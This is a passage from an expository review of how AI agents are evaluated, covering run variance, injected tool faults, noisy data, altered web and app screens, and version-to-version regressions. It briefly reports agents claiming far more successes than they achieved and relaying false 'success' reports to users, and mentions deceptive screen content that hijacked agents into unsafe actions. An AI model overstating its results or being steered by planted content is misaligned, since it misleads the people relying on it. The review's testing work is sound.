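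Wiedmann and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such runs can itself bias the estimate, because it selects runs by their results. The direction of the effect also varies. On a task about folding RNA, the configurations' share fell from 45.7% to 35.2% when the researchers left out the failed attempts, probably because failures were concentrated in certain configurations and so had counted as differences between them. Neither calculation includes runs that submitted no answer, which made up 19% of runs across all four tasks.

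Counting only genuine attempts also reduces the number of runs a comparison needs. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per configuration, which is enough for a reliability of 0.8 among genuine attempts. Reaching 0.8 takes seven runs if all completed runs are counted.

Information had the largest effect in the main experiments. Every completed run matched the specialist model's reference score when the agent had a full recipe for the redshift task. With no extra information, about 90% of completed runs failed to beat the trivial answer by the required margin. Information naturally explains a lot of the variance when configurations range from no help to a full recipe, so the 46.1% applies to this set of configurations and not to agents in general. The order of importance also changed with the model, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the time limit mattered more than the information.

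### What to record

Two scores are comparable if the conditions behind them match, or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter. To check this, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the scaffold's version, the prompt and any other information the agent received
- the benchmark's version
- the guaranteed allocation and kill threshold for memory, the processor limits, and the limits on time and tokens
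- the number of runs, their dates, and how the testers counted crashes, timeouts and missing answers

Requiring everyone to use the same specified resource limits does not guarantee matching results. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official entries for Terminal-Bench 2.0 had to include five runs per task and leave the time, processor, memory and storage limits unchanged. When Anthropic's servers applied the specified limits exactly, the results still differed from the leaderboard's.

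How a study treats crashes can matter just as much. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed, they excluded runs with infrastructure errors, about 27% of the original runs. Excluding them makes sense for studying a model's mistakes, but a company whose agent crashes that often needs to count the crashes. The date of a run also matters because the load on a provider's servers changes. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day but didn't measure the effect.

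Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a three-part version number that shows which old scores remain valid. A change to the agent's environment raises the first part, and testers must rerun the affected tasks. A change to the tests alone raises the second, and testers can regrade saved results. Smaller changes raise the third and leave old results valid.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points until testers document and match their resource settings. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. A company choosing between them would learn more by running both on its own tasks, under the same limits as its live service.

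## Experiments that inject tool faults and noisy data

The memory and time limits changed Terminal-Bench scores by accident, but other researchers deliberately make an agent's tools fail, corrupt the data it receives or muddle the user's request. They then measure how far the agent's success rate falls.

### How to build a fault test

A fault test starts with a task that has a known correct outcome. In the lamp case, the customer should end up with a single refund of $60 on her original card. The tester then makes a change that leaves this outcome correct, for example:

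- Timeout: the order lookup returns an error instead of an answer.
- Rate limit: the payment service refuses a call because it has received too many, and asks the agent to wait.
- Truncated reply: the order record breaks off halfway.
- Renamed field: "purchase_date" becomes "order_date".
- Rephrased request: the customer tells the same story in other words, with irrelevant details.

The tester resets the database, runs the agent again and compares the final state with the correct one. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts this idea from metamorphic testing, which checks whether two inputs that should lead to the same result actually do. Testers can alter web pages and app screens in the same way.

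A fair test has to leave the agent a way to succeed. The agent can recover from a single timeout on an order lookup by trying again, but it can't recover a purchase date if the only copy was in the missing half of a truncated record. A timeout on a payment to the customer is harder to judge. If the money went out before the connection dropped, an immediate retry pays the customer twice, so the agent should check the payment record first.

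A planned fault also has to occur during the run for the test to measure its effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planned at most one fault per run on 24 multi-step tasks. Timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs meant to contain them, but faults tied to a particular tool occurred in only 71% to 74%, because the agent didn't always call that tool. Kraishan excluded runs in which the planned fault didn't occur, which is reasonable but makes the comparison slightly uneven, since runs that skipped a necessary tool still count in the fault-free group.

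Many tests set a probability of failure for each tool call. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that longer tasks therefore have more faults. At 20% per call, a task with two calls has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten calls has an 89% chance. An agent may therefore do worse on long tasks simply because more tool calls fail.

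Fixed random seeds make the faults repeatable. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), the same seed replays a fault plan exactly. The same plan can still affect two agents differently, because a fault on the third call may hit a lookup for one and a payment for the other. The paper on self-healing systems describes its fault conditions as matched across methods, but each fault's seed depends partly on the method, so two methods could face different faults.

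Finally, the tester needs to know how often the result would have changed without the fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a tool a wrong but valid-looking input and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. A single clean run is an unreliable baseline. Kraishan tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Reporting a tool as missing was the only fault that clearly lowered this figure, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values were within ordinary run-to-run variation.

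Kraishan used each model's own clean run as the reference, so that a model wouldn't lose credit for tasks it couldn't do even without faults. But the clean run may be wrong, in which case an agent that solves the task after a fault counts as not having recovered.

### Measuring the damage

Suppose a tester tries M perturbations on each of N tasks, and s_im is 1 if the agent succeeds on task i under perturbation m and 0 if it fails. Xu defines two scores:

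average success = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_m s_im

worst-case success = (1/N) Σ_i min_m s_im

Worst-case success counts a task only if the agent solves it under every perturbation. This suits teams that can't predict which fault will come next, but with one run per perturbation the score also counts random failures that the perturbations didn't cause. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task with or without perturbations, ten harmless perturbations give a worst-case success of only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Ten undisturbed runs of each task would give the same expected score, the agent's pass^10, so the tester would have to compare the two to see whether the perturbations did any harm.

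Two further scores compare A_p, the accuracy under perturbation, with A_0, the accuracy without it:

absolute drop = A_0 − A_p

robustness ratio = A_p / A_0

The absolute drop in accuracy and the ratio of accuracy retained can give different impressions of the same agents. When Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, made the first tool call fail, Llama-3.2-3B lost 17.4 points from a starting accuracy of 51.8%, and Qwen3-14B lost 25.0 points from 74.9%. Llama had the smaller absolute drop, but both models kept about two-thirds of their accuracy. The absolute drop measures how many more of a shop's customers the agent will fail. The ratio is better for comparing agents of unequal strength, although it becomes unstable when the starting accuracy, A_0, is small.

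Some researchers cap the ratio at 1 so that no agent can appear more than perfectly robust. The cap hides the gains that some perturbations produce. For instance, a redundant tool can make it clearer what the right tool is for. If an agent rises from 80% to 88% under one perturbation and falls from 80% to 72% under another, its average ratio is 1.00 without the cap and 0.95 with it.

The cap also biases the score downward when a perturbation has no effect. Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 80% with and without the perturbation, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, as it would with 64 independent runs. The uncapped ratio averages about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.088 (√2 × 0.05/0.8). It falls below 1 by chance about half the time, and the cap lowers to 1 the higher values that would have balanced these. Capping a bell curve at its mean lowers the average by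 0.4 standard deviations, so the capped ratio averages about 0.965. The shop would wrongly conclude that the perturbation reduces the agent's successes by 3.5%.

Averaging over many perturbations doesn't remove this bias, because each capped ratio contains it. Running four times as many tests halves it. The bias is also larger for weaker agents, so a ranking by capped ratio favours accurate agents even if all of them are equally robust. With 64 runs per condition and a true accuracy of 40%, a harmless perturbation gives a capped ratio of about 0.92 on average. Reporting an uncapped ratio or the absolute drop in accuracy, with a confidence interval from a paired analysis, avoids the bias.

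### Noisy users and noisy tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched records of conversations between users and agents for common problems. They sorted these into user noise, such as vague, contradictory or rambling instructions, and tool noise, such as failed calls and missing, false or irrelevant data. They added both kinds to τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to tau-bench, and to VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel. They added only tool noise to two sets of search questions, which involve no conversation with a user.

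A language model generates the noise. The researchers tuned its instructions to lower the performance of a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions for every model. The results therefore show how agents perform under deliberately harmful noise, which is probably worse than ordinary faults.

The reported average drop in accuracy is 20.8%. This is a percentage of the original score and not a number of points, as the averages of the published scores show:

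| Tasks | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | not tested | 29% |

Scores dropped by about 11 points on average across the five noisy conditions. Tool noise on τ²-bench caused an average drop twice as large, and even GPT-5.2, one of the newest models tested, fell from 81% to 61%. Noise in the middle of a run usually did more damage than noise near the start or end.

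Wang and colleagues also conclude that models which reason at length before answering are generally less robust, because they build elaborate explanations around false data. The published scores don't support this. On average, the reasoning models kept a larger share of their accuracy than the other models in four of the five noisy conditions, all except search questions. With tool noise on τ²-bench, they kept 69%, compared with 62% for the others.

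Kraishan's evidence on reasoning is more direct because it compares related models on the same faults. The reasoning models detected problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

### Which faults do the most harm

Broad categories such as "tool noise" combine faults that agents handle well with faults that they handle badly. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, separated them by the point at which they enter a tool call. The agent gets a request, chooses one of several tools, fills in the inputs and interprets the reply. The researchers ran seven models on 15,456 such cases, using simulated tools that always return the same answer to the same call. Average success was:

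| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Running conditions (timeouts, outages, stale or partial results) | 68.8% |
| The data that the tool returned | 45.5% |

Corrupted output was the main weakness of every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best with 56.8%. Within this category, success was lowest, at 14.2%, when part of the returned evidence was missing.

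Some of the missing-evidence cases were unfair because too little evidence remained to recover even part of the answer. A human reviewer examined 60 of them and judged the answer at least partly recoverable in all 20 mild cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and seven of the 20 severe ones. Zheng and colleagues contrast the reviewer's overall figure of 68% with the best model's success rate of 28% on missing evidence. This gap exaggerates the models' weakness, because the reviewer only had to say that a partial answer was possible, whereas the model had to give the exact answer. The main finding still holds, since excluding the missing-evidence cases would raise success with corrupted output to only about 56%, the lowest of the four categories.

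Kraishan's results suggest that bad data is so harmful because agents often fail to notice it. When a tool returned an explicit error, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they detected the corruption, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

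Agents don't always recover easily from explicit errors. In *AgentNoiseBench*, failed calls were the most damaging type of tool noise, while the timeouts in Kraishan's experiment had little effect. One likely reason for the difference is that each of Kraishan's faults happened only once, so a second attempt would work. Retrying would not help while a service stayed down.

Zhou and colleagues based their 22 changes on documented failures, mostly from bug reports for real agent software. They tested 21 models, all but one of them open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points with duplicate or redundant tools, by about 30 after an error on the first tool call, and by about 40 with misleading information about the tools. In the last case, the agent typically failed by choosing a tool whose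 name suggested it was fast or cheap, even though its description listed a higher cost.

A difference in method may explain why this result differs from that of *ToolRobustBench*, where new tool names and descriptions did little harm. Zheng and colleagues mostly made the right tool harder to recognise, while Zhou and colleagues also made a wrong one more attractive. The type of change also mattered for the user's request. Paraphrases were harmless in one benchmark, while requests with gaps, distractions or contradictions lowered scores by 20 points in the other. An agent's score for "robustness to wording" therefore depends heavily on how the tester changed the wording.

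The 40-point figure is also uncertain because the two accuracies come from different sets of tasks. The clean score covers all of the benchmark's 199 tasks, but the totals imply that only about 128 of them have versions with misleading tool information. If the other 71 or so were easier than average, part of the drop would come from the difference in tasks.

The test of failed calls has a different weakness. It gives an agent full credit for making the correct call after the error and none for stopping, even when the error is a refusal of permission. *ToolRobustBench* treats such refusals as usually not worth retrying. If a payment system rejects a refund agent's call because the agent isn't authorised, the shop would much rather the agent stopped and asked someone.

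### Faults in combination

Real faults can occur together. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs, such as a contradictory request followed by a tool reply with competing answers. At medium strength, average success was 44.8% with both faults and 62.1% with only the more damaging fault of each pair. At full strength, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. They conclude that single-fault results don't predict how an agent will handle combined faults.

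Comparing performance under both faults with performance under the worse one is a weak test, because two separate faults should normally be harder to handle than one. If an agent keeps 80% of its accuracy under one fault and 70% under another, and the faults act independently, it should keep 56% under both. This rule, applied to the averages in *ToolRobustBench*, predicts about 56% success at medium strength and 22% at full strength. The prediction is too high at medium strength, where the faults seem to make each other worse, but close at full strength.

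Individual pairs were less predictable. In two of the ten combinations of pair and strength, the models succeeded more often than with the worse fault alone, by 11 and 8 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a second fault can make the problem more obvious, for instance by adding a clear error message. Chance may also have contributed, since each model attempted only 16 cases per combination. A shop worried about a particular combination, such as a slow payment service during a sale, has to test that combination.

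### Training agents on faults

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a model more robust. They borrowed a method from robotics called domain randomisation, in which engineers train a robot in many different simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation. They used an existing reinforcement-learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones. The alterations included typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed tool calls.

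Accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed (64.3%, compared with 63.8% under the original recipe). Misleading tool information lowered accuracy by 33.1 points, down from 45.0. The loss from failed calls also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the model's training included no failed calls.

The researchers attribute this to persistence. Failures in which the model gave up after an error fell from 380 to about 240, but those in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. The benchmark counts both as failures, but a refund agent that gives up leaves the customer waiting, while one that makes a wrong call may send money to the wrong person.

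Much of the benefit came from training on the same kind of problem as the test. Training with only wording changes and duplicate tools raised accuracy on tests with misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including examples of misleading information in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%.

A second recipe introduces noise gradually. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) add noise to at most half of the training runs and increase the difficulty whenever the gap between success rates with and without noise falls below 5 points. On the noisy food-delivery tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% after this training and 16.0% after the same training without noise. When the researchers put noise into every run, the model scored only 13.3%, worse than with no noise at all. The gradual method also slightly raised scores on clean tasks.

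Several of the same researchers built *AgentNoiseBench*, and the training noise follows nearly the same categories as the test noise. The improvement may be smaller for types of faults absent from training.

### The reliability surface

All of these experiments vary the faults or the wording and report an average. Gupta proposes combining them with repeated runs in a single function:

R(k, ε, λ) = E[pass^k under rewording of strength ε and faults of intensity λ]

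where E is the average over tasks. R(1, 0, 0) is ordinary pass@1. R(8, 0.2, 0.1) is the probability that an agent succeeds eight times out of eight when users phrase things awkwardly and some tool calls fail. The function defines a surface, and its slopes show which kind of stress hurts most. An agent might tolerate awkward wording and failed calls separately but fail when it gets both.

The proposal is useful, but the paper's evidence is thin. Gupta tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks with two runs per setting. The main result is that Gemini's success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests were reworded, a difference of 14 runs out of 160. Gupta also reports that rate limits are the most harmful fault, because success was 2.5 points lower with them than with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of 80.

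The paper also summarises each agent by the volume under its surface, which depends on arbitrary choices of scale. A rewording strength of 0.2 means the tester combined certain kinds of edit, while a fault intensity of 0.2 means somewhat under 20% of tool calls fail, so there is no reason to treat the two as equivalent. Stretching one scale would change the volumes and could change which agent has the larger one.

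A convincing surface would take many more runs. Testing 100 tasks at four levels of rewording and four levels of faults, and running each combination eight times, would take 12,800 runs per agent.

### Whether the agent could have known

Suppose the shop's payment tool reports "success" but sends no money, and the agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way. A fault test would record that the agent accepted false data. The agent may have ignored evidence of the failure, or it may never have seen any. These two problems need different remedies, even though the final result is the same.

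He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that fault tests often can't distinguish an agent that used false data despite seeing evidence against it from one that hadn't yet seen that evidence. An agent chooses its own steps, so it also determines what evidence it sees. For each run, the researchers record when the agent first uses the affected information and when it has first seen enough evidence to contradict the false version. A tester can say that the agent relied on false data despite the evidence only if the agent saw that evidence first.

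Evidence against the false data must come from a source at least as authoritative, concern the same order or booking, and be enough to contradict the false claim given only what the agent can see. For example, a list of a lamp's available colours doesn't show that the order record has the wrong colour unless the agent also knows which product number the customer bought.

He et al. built 120 cases from tau-bench's retail and airline tasks, 30 for each of four faults. For every case, they confirmed that an agent could find the contradicting evidence in time through normal use of its tools. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,191 runs with faults. Each model had to solve the clean version of a task before it received the faulty one.

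The fault closest to the refund example was a change to a flight booking that the tool reported as successful but never made. In the main analysis, which used one run per model and case, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent noticed in time that the booking hadn't changed in 17 of those 101 runs, noticed too late in 27, and never noticed in the other 57.

An overall figure of 72% (101 of 141 runs) would therefore be a poor measure of how often agents disregard evidence. The rate should be calculated only over runs in which the evidence arrived in time. The published shares imply that there were 57 such runs, and agents relied on the false report in 17 of them (30%). They relied on it in all 84 of the other runs, as expected, since they had just read "success" and nothing to the contrary. He and colleagues caution that such comparisons don't prove that the timing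 caused the difference, since a model that checks more often may also be more careful in other ways.

The models differed widely in how often they checked the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna saw in time that it was unchanged in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged booking in its 30 runs and relied on the report every time. Its 100% reliance rate therefore doesn't measure how it handles contradictory evidence, because it never saw any.

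For a shop, the 72% still matters, because checking that a payment went through is part of the agent's job and a customer whose refund never arrives doesn't care whether the agent overlooked the evidence or failed to look for it. The distinction matters when someone tries to fix the agent, because the shop can make the agent look for evidence if it isn't already doing so. He and colleagues compared versions of the same test with and without a cue to read the booking again. Without the cue, agents reread the booking in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

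More checking wouldn't help with every fault. In another test, the researchers moved the date of a return flight earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs, although the contradiction was visible from the start. When the tool reported the wrong type of payment method, again with contradicting evidence already visible, agents used the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

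An agent's final message doesn't reliably show what happened earlier in the run. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence about the booking arrived too late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence arrived in time, the agent still endorsed it. A tester who looked only at the final messages would rate the late group higher, even though those agents had already passed on false information, and a later correction doesn't necessarily undo any harm.

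Reading every run for these details is slow, and automated analysis isn't yet good enough to replace it. He and colleagues gave a language model the full record of each run and an explanation of the fault. In only 49% of the relevant runs, the model found the exact step where the agent first relied on the false data. It also judged 20 runs in which the agent had met a fault but hadn't relied on it, and wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them.

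## Experiments that alter web pages and app screens

Suppose the shop's refund agent cannot access the order database directly and has to use the same web page as the shop's staff. It finds the lamp order on the screen, clicks "Refund", types $60 and confirms. Designers build such pages for people, who hardly notice when a button moves, a cookie notice covers half the screen or the order list takes three seconds to load. Any of these can make an agent's action miss its target. The page may also look different to each member of staff, and if the shop rents its software, the supplier can redesign the page overnight.

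### How an agent perceives a page

An agent can receive a page in three forms, and many agents combine them:

- The page structure, or DOM, is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. It can change completely while the page looks the same, and it can contain hidden elements that no visitor sees.
- The accessibility tree is a simplified version of that structure, which browsers produce for blind users' screen readers. It lists buttons and fields by their labels, so a button with an icon and no label is hard to identify.
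- A screenshot contains only pixels, and the agent picks a position to click. Clutter in the page's code doesn't matter, but colours, text size and layout do. A transparent advertisement over a button is invisible in the screenshot and still intercepts the click.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents simple tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in eight versions of the same six apps. UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, did worse when the apps had a dark theme. Kimi-VL, which also received the accessibility tree, did worst when the apps were in German or contained misleading text. Its average success ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. These models are now old. For several agents, the standard deviation of success was more than twice as large overall as within one version, so over three-quarters of the variance came from the choice of version.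 A benchmark with one fixed copy of each app would miss this variation.

An agent that clicks on positions also depends on the page staying still until it clicks. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested a Qwen model on a page where a banner moved the target button after two seconds. Clicks at the original position missed in all 100 trials. When a small program looked up the button's new position just before each click, all 100 clicks hit, even though the model answered no faster.

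Asking the model to look again before it clicks can make it miss. When the target was a balloon drifting at two pixels a second, the model's first click always hit, but a second model call delayed the click so much that it always missed. The lookup worked better because it took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate one for each kind of task. An agent that names the button instead of giving a position leaves this lookup to the browser, so it should avoid this failure.

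### StressWeb

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites, including a shop, an email service and an online file manager. The agents received both screenshots and the page's HTML code, and had up to 100 steps per task. The researchers scored checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so the results give partial credit. The averages of the published model scores are:

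| What the researchers changed | Checkpoints passed | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9% | 62 |
| Hidden, decoy and fragmented elements in the code | 49.8% | 64 |
| Moved, rotated and resized elements | 45.8% | 64 |
| Clicks and typing that failed 35% of the time | 46.1% | 67 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 |
| Single clicks remapped to double clicks, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 |
| The same remapping without a notice | 26.2% | 91 |

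Clutter in the code caused the smallest average drop, but the drop appeared in all eight models. Computer science students passed every checkpoint under every condition, so the altered tasks were still solvable. On the unaltered sites, the agents already passed only about half the checkpoints and averaged 62 steps, compared with about seven for the students. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and stronger agents may have different weaknesses.

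The remapping lowered scores by far the most. On the affected controls, a single click only selected the item, and the agent had to double-click to open or confirm it. One version of each site displayed a notice explaining this. The notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0% but GLM-4.6V's only from 20.5% to 20.8%, so some models hardly used the information.

Bai and colleagues also counted the runs in which an agent took the same action at least twice in a row. This happened in 58.4% of runs on the unaltered sites, in 96.6% with remapping and a notice, and in 96.0% with remapping alone. The measure treats a single repeat the same as an endless loop, although some repeats are sensible, such as clicking again when the first click has no effect.

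The total number of repeats is more informative. It rose from 1,599 on the unaltered sites to 4,874 with unannounced remapping, and one run contained 92 identical actions in a row. Runs were also about 46% longer, but that explains only part of the threefold increase. Every published percentage is a multiple of 1/149, which suggests that the percentages come from one run of each task, perhaps by a single model rather than all eight.

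The remapping has some merit as a model of real change, because some online file managers open files with a double click and the students worked out the rule without help. But the fall to 26.2% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary redesign would do, because a redesigned refund page would hardly ever start to require double clicks. It would be more likely to rename the button, move it into a menu or add a confirmation step. The fall is better evidence that agents often don't notice that a click had no effect, or don't act on it, which could cause trouble on any page. Under some conditions the agents also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

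### RealGUINoise

Most agents in use today differ in much more than their model. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven complete agents on saved copies of real web pages from sites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, and on five Android apps. They added 42 kinds of disturbance, including cookie banners, tiny text, misleading titles and incoming phone calls. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8.

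Each agent made three runs per task, with at most ten steps each, and got credit if any run succeeded. Every agent did worse with the disturbances. The strongest, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The two phone agents both solved 40.0% of tasks on clean screens, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7% and AppAgent to 8.6%, losing 78.6% of its successes. There were only 35 phone tasks, so Mobile-Agent-E solved nine with disturbances and AppAgent solved three.

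Counting the best of three runs can hide a large loss of reliability. If an agent's success rate on a task drops from 90% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in three runs drops only from 99.9% to 88%. The ten-step limit can make the loss look larger, because closing a pop-up uses a step that the agent may need later.

Agents lost 35.3% of their successes when timing was disturbed, for example by delays or interruptions. They lost 26.7% when content was misleading or contradictory, 23.1% when controls behaved unexpectedly, and 16.0% when appearance changed. The figures for single kinds of disturbance are much less certain, because 207 tasks divided among 42 kinds leaves about five tasks for each on average. The 100% loss reported for incoming calls could therefore mean that an agent failed on only a couple of tasks it had previously solved.

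The results for changes in appearance seem to show which way of perceiving a page is safest:

| Agent | What it perceives | What it selects | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text output from its tools | A tool | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | A position | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | A position | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot with recognised text and icons | A position | 12.5% |
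| WebVoyager | Marked-up screenshot and element text | An element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Page structure and screenshot | An element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot and list of elements | An element | 62.5% |

All three agents that select positions lost less than all three that select elements. The shop can't conclude from this that it should buy an agent that clicks on positions. Wu and colleagues warn that such patterns are "exploratory rather than causal", because the agents also differ in platform, planning, memory and how they recover from mistakes. One of them also has a different model. The phone agents' percentages imply that each had solved only eight of these tasks on clean screens, of which AppAgent lost five and Mobile-Agent-E one. A proper test would change only how a single agent selects its target.

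The disturbances also changed the steps the agents took. Wu and colleagues measured the edit distance between clean and noisy runs, relative to the length of the clean run. It averaged 0.81 even when both runs succeeded, though part of that is probably ordinary run-to-run variation.

Noise also made the agents less safe. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of runs on clean screens but only 78.6% on noisy ones. Some of the noise was deliberately deceptive and led to a page announcing that the agent had been hijacked, so the drop reflects deliberate deception as well as ordinary distractions.

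### Screens that differ from user to user

Phone screens also vary between users. Two people who open the same app see different messages, videos and orders, and an agent has to find the right one among them. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled ten simulated apps with content for ten user profiles from an existing dataset. They tested six open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, on 120 tasks per user. Half the tasks involved an item that every user had, and half involved something from the user's own content.

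The models succeeded on 50.0% of tasks on average, but each model completed between 16.7% and 25.8% of the tasks for every one of the ten users. A developer who tried an agent only on her own phone could easily conclude that it can do a task when it fails at that task for many of her customers.

Average success ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another, a gap of 9.3 points. If every result were a coin toss unaffected by the user, the highest and lowest of ten averages, each based on 720 results, would typically differ by about 6 points. But on the items that all users shared, where the instructions were identical, the gap was 6.9 points, and coin tosses would typically produce about 8 with only 360 results per user. The most closely controlled comparison therefore leaves it unclear whether some users get worse results overall. Park and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero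 and did not report repeat runs, which would have helped settle this.

The evidence is stronger on which parts of a task are hard for agents. In every model, success on individual steps was an average of 12 points lower where the screen showed personal content than where it showed the same controls to everyone. Agents often chose a similar item before scrolling far enough to see the right one. In one run, an agent opened a post with a title similar to that of the post it was looking for instead of scrolling further.

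The researchers found a smaller difference in recordings from the phones of 83 real people. The models predicted every action in a stretch of a recording correctly 4.9 percentage points less often when the stretch contained text unique to one user. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal content, because the apps, tasks and number of actions also differed, and a longer stretch gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

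Training on ordinary demonstrations raised one model's average success from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training, which rewarded success on the personal parts of the screen and compared results across users, raised the two figures to 64.5% and 27.5%. None of the ten test users appeared in the training, but the researchers chose the training tasks partly by looking at earlier results for those users.

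### Synthetic noise and natural variation

A synthetic perturbation changes one thing and keeps the rest of the page the same, so if success falls, the tester has a good idea why. But the tester has to choose which changes to make and how severe they are, and may choose badly. Live websites have a realistic mix of changes, but the tester doesn't control them. A shop may change its catalogue between two runs or show a trial layout to only some visitors. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) adds that a failure on a live site combines the agent's limits with whatever the site didn't allow or explain. It also notes that later studies on live sites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested.

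In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built working copies of three real online shops and ran GPT-5 on matching tasks in both. It succeeded on 72.7% of tasks in the real shops and 72.4% in the copies. The gap was larger for particular kinds of task. GPT-5 found the returns policy 44.4% of the time in the real shops and 66.7% in the copies, which had shorter policy pages and cleaner code. It did worse in the copies on other kinds of task, such as long ones, which kept the overall rates almost equal.

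In 26.8% of matched runs, the agent succeeded in one version of the shop and failed in the other. Some of these differences would occur even if both runs used the same version. The copies predicted average success well but were much less reliable for predicting whether a given run would fail.

This is better evidence of predictive value than the noise benchmarks StressWeb and RealGUINoise offer, since neither compares its scores with results on live sites. *WebForge* (2026) tries to combine the approaches by adding pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays to generated sites that use real images and text. That makes the sites more realistic, but the developers still have to choose how often each disturbance appears.

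Frequency matters as much as severity for predicting failures. In StressWeb, pop-ups lowered agents' scores by about 11 points and unannounced remapping by about 28. If the refund agent encountered a pop-up in half its runs and a remapped button in one run out of 100, pop-ups would lower its average score by 5.5 points and remapping by 0.3. The shop can estimate those frequencies by recording pop-ups and remapped buttons on its own pages for a few weeks.

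## Comparisons of one model version with the next

Suppose the provider of the refund agent's model releases a new version. The shop runs the old and new versions once each on the same 100 requests, and the success rate rises from 70% to 75%. The new version may have solved five more requests and still handled all those that used to work, or it may have solved 20 more and failed 15 that used to work. The second case is riskier because the shop has built its routines around what the old version could do. For instance, staff may have stopped checking exchanges because the agent always got them right.

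### Negative flips

A negative flip is a task that the old version solved and the new one fails. If b tasks are negative flips, c tasks go from failure to success, and there are N tasks in total, then

change in success rate = (c − b)/N

negative flip rate = b/(number of tasks the old version solved)

rate of changed outcomes = (b + c)/N

If the old version passes 70 of 100 tasks, and the new version passes 20 that the old one failed but fails 15 that the old one passed, then 35% of outcomes have changed. The negative flip rate, which is the share of previously passed tasks that the new version fails, is 15/70, or 21%. According to Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, the idea of negative flips reached language models in 2021 from research on image recognition. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue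 whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 named the howler monkey.

New failures can cancel much of the gain from a change to an agent. *The Regression Tax* (2026) measured the effect of giving agents "skills", packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. The skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses offset 59% of the gains. Agents with equal average scores can also fail on largely different tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 of 555 tasks. Only 34 of each model's 104 failures were common to all three.

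### How much an unchanged agent seems to lose

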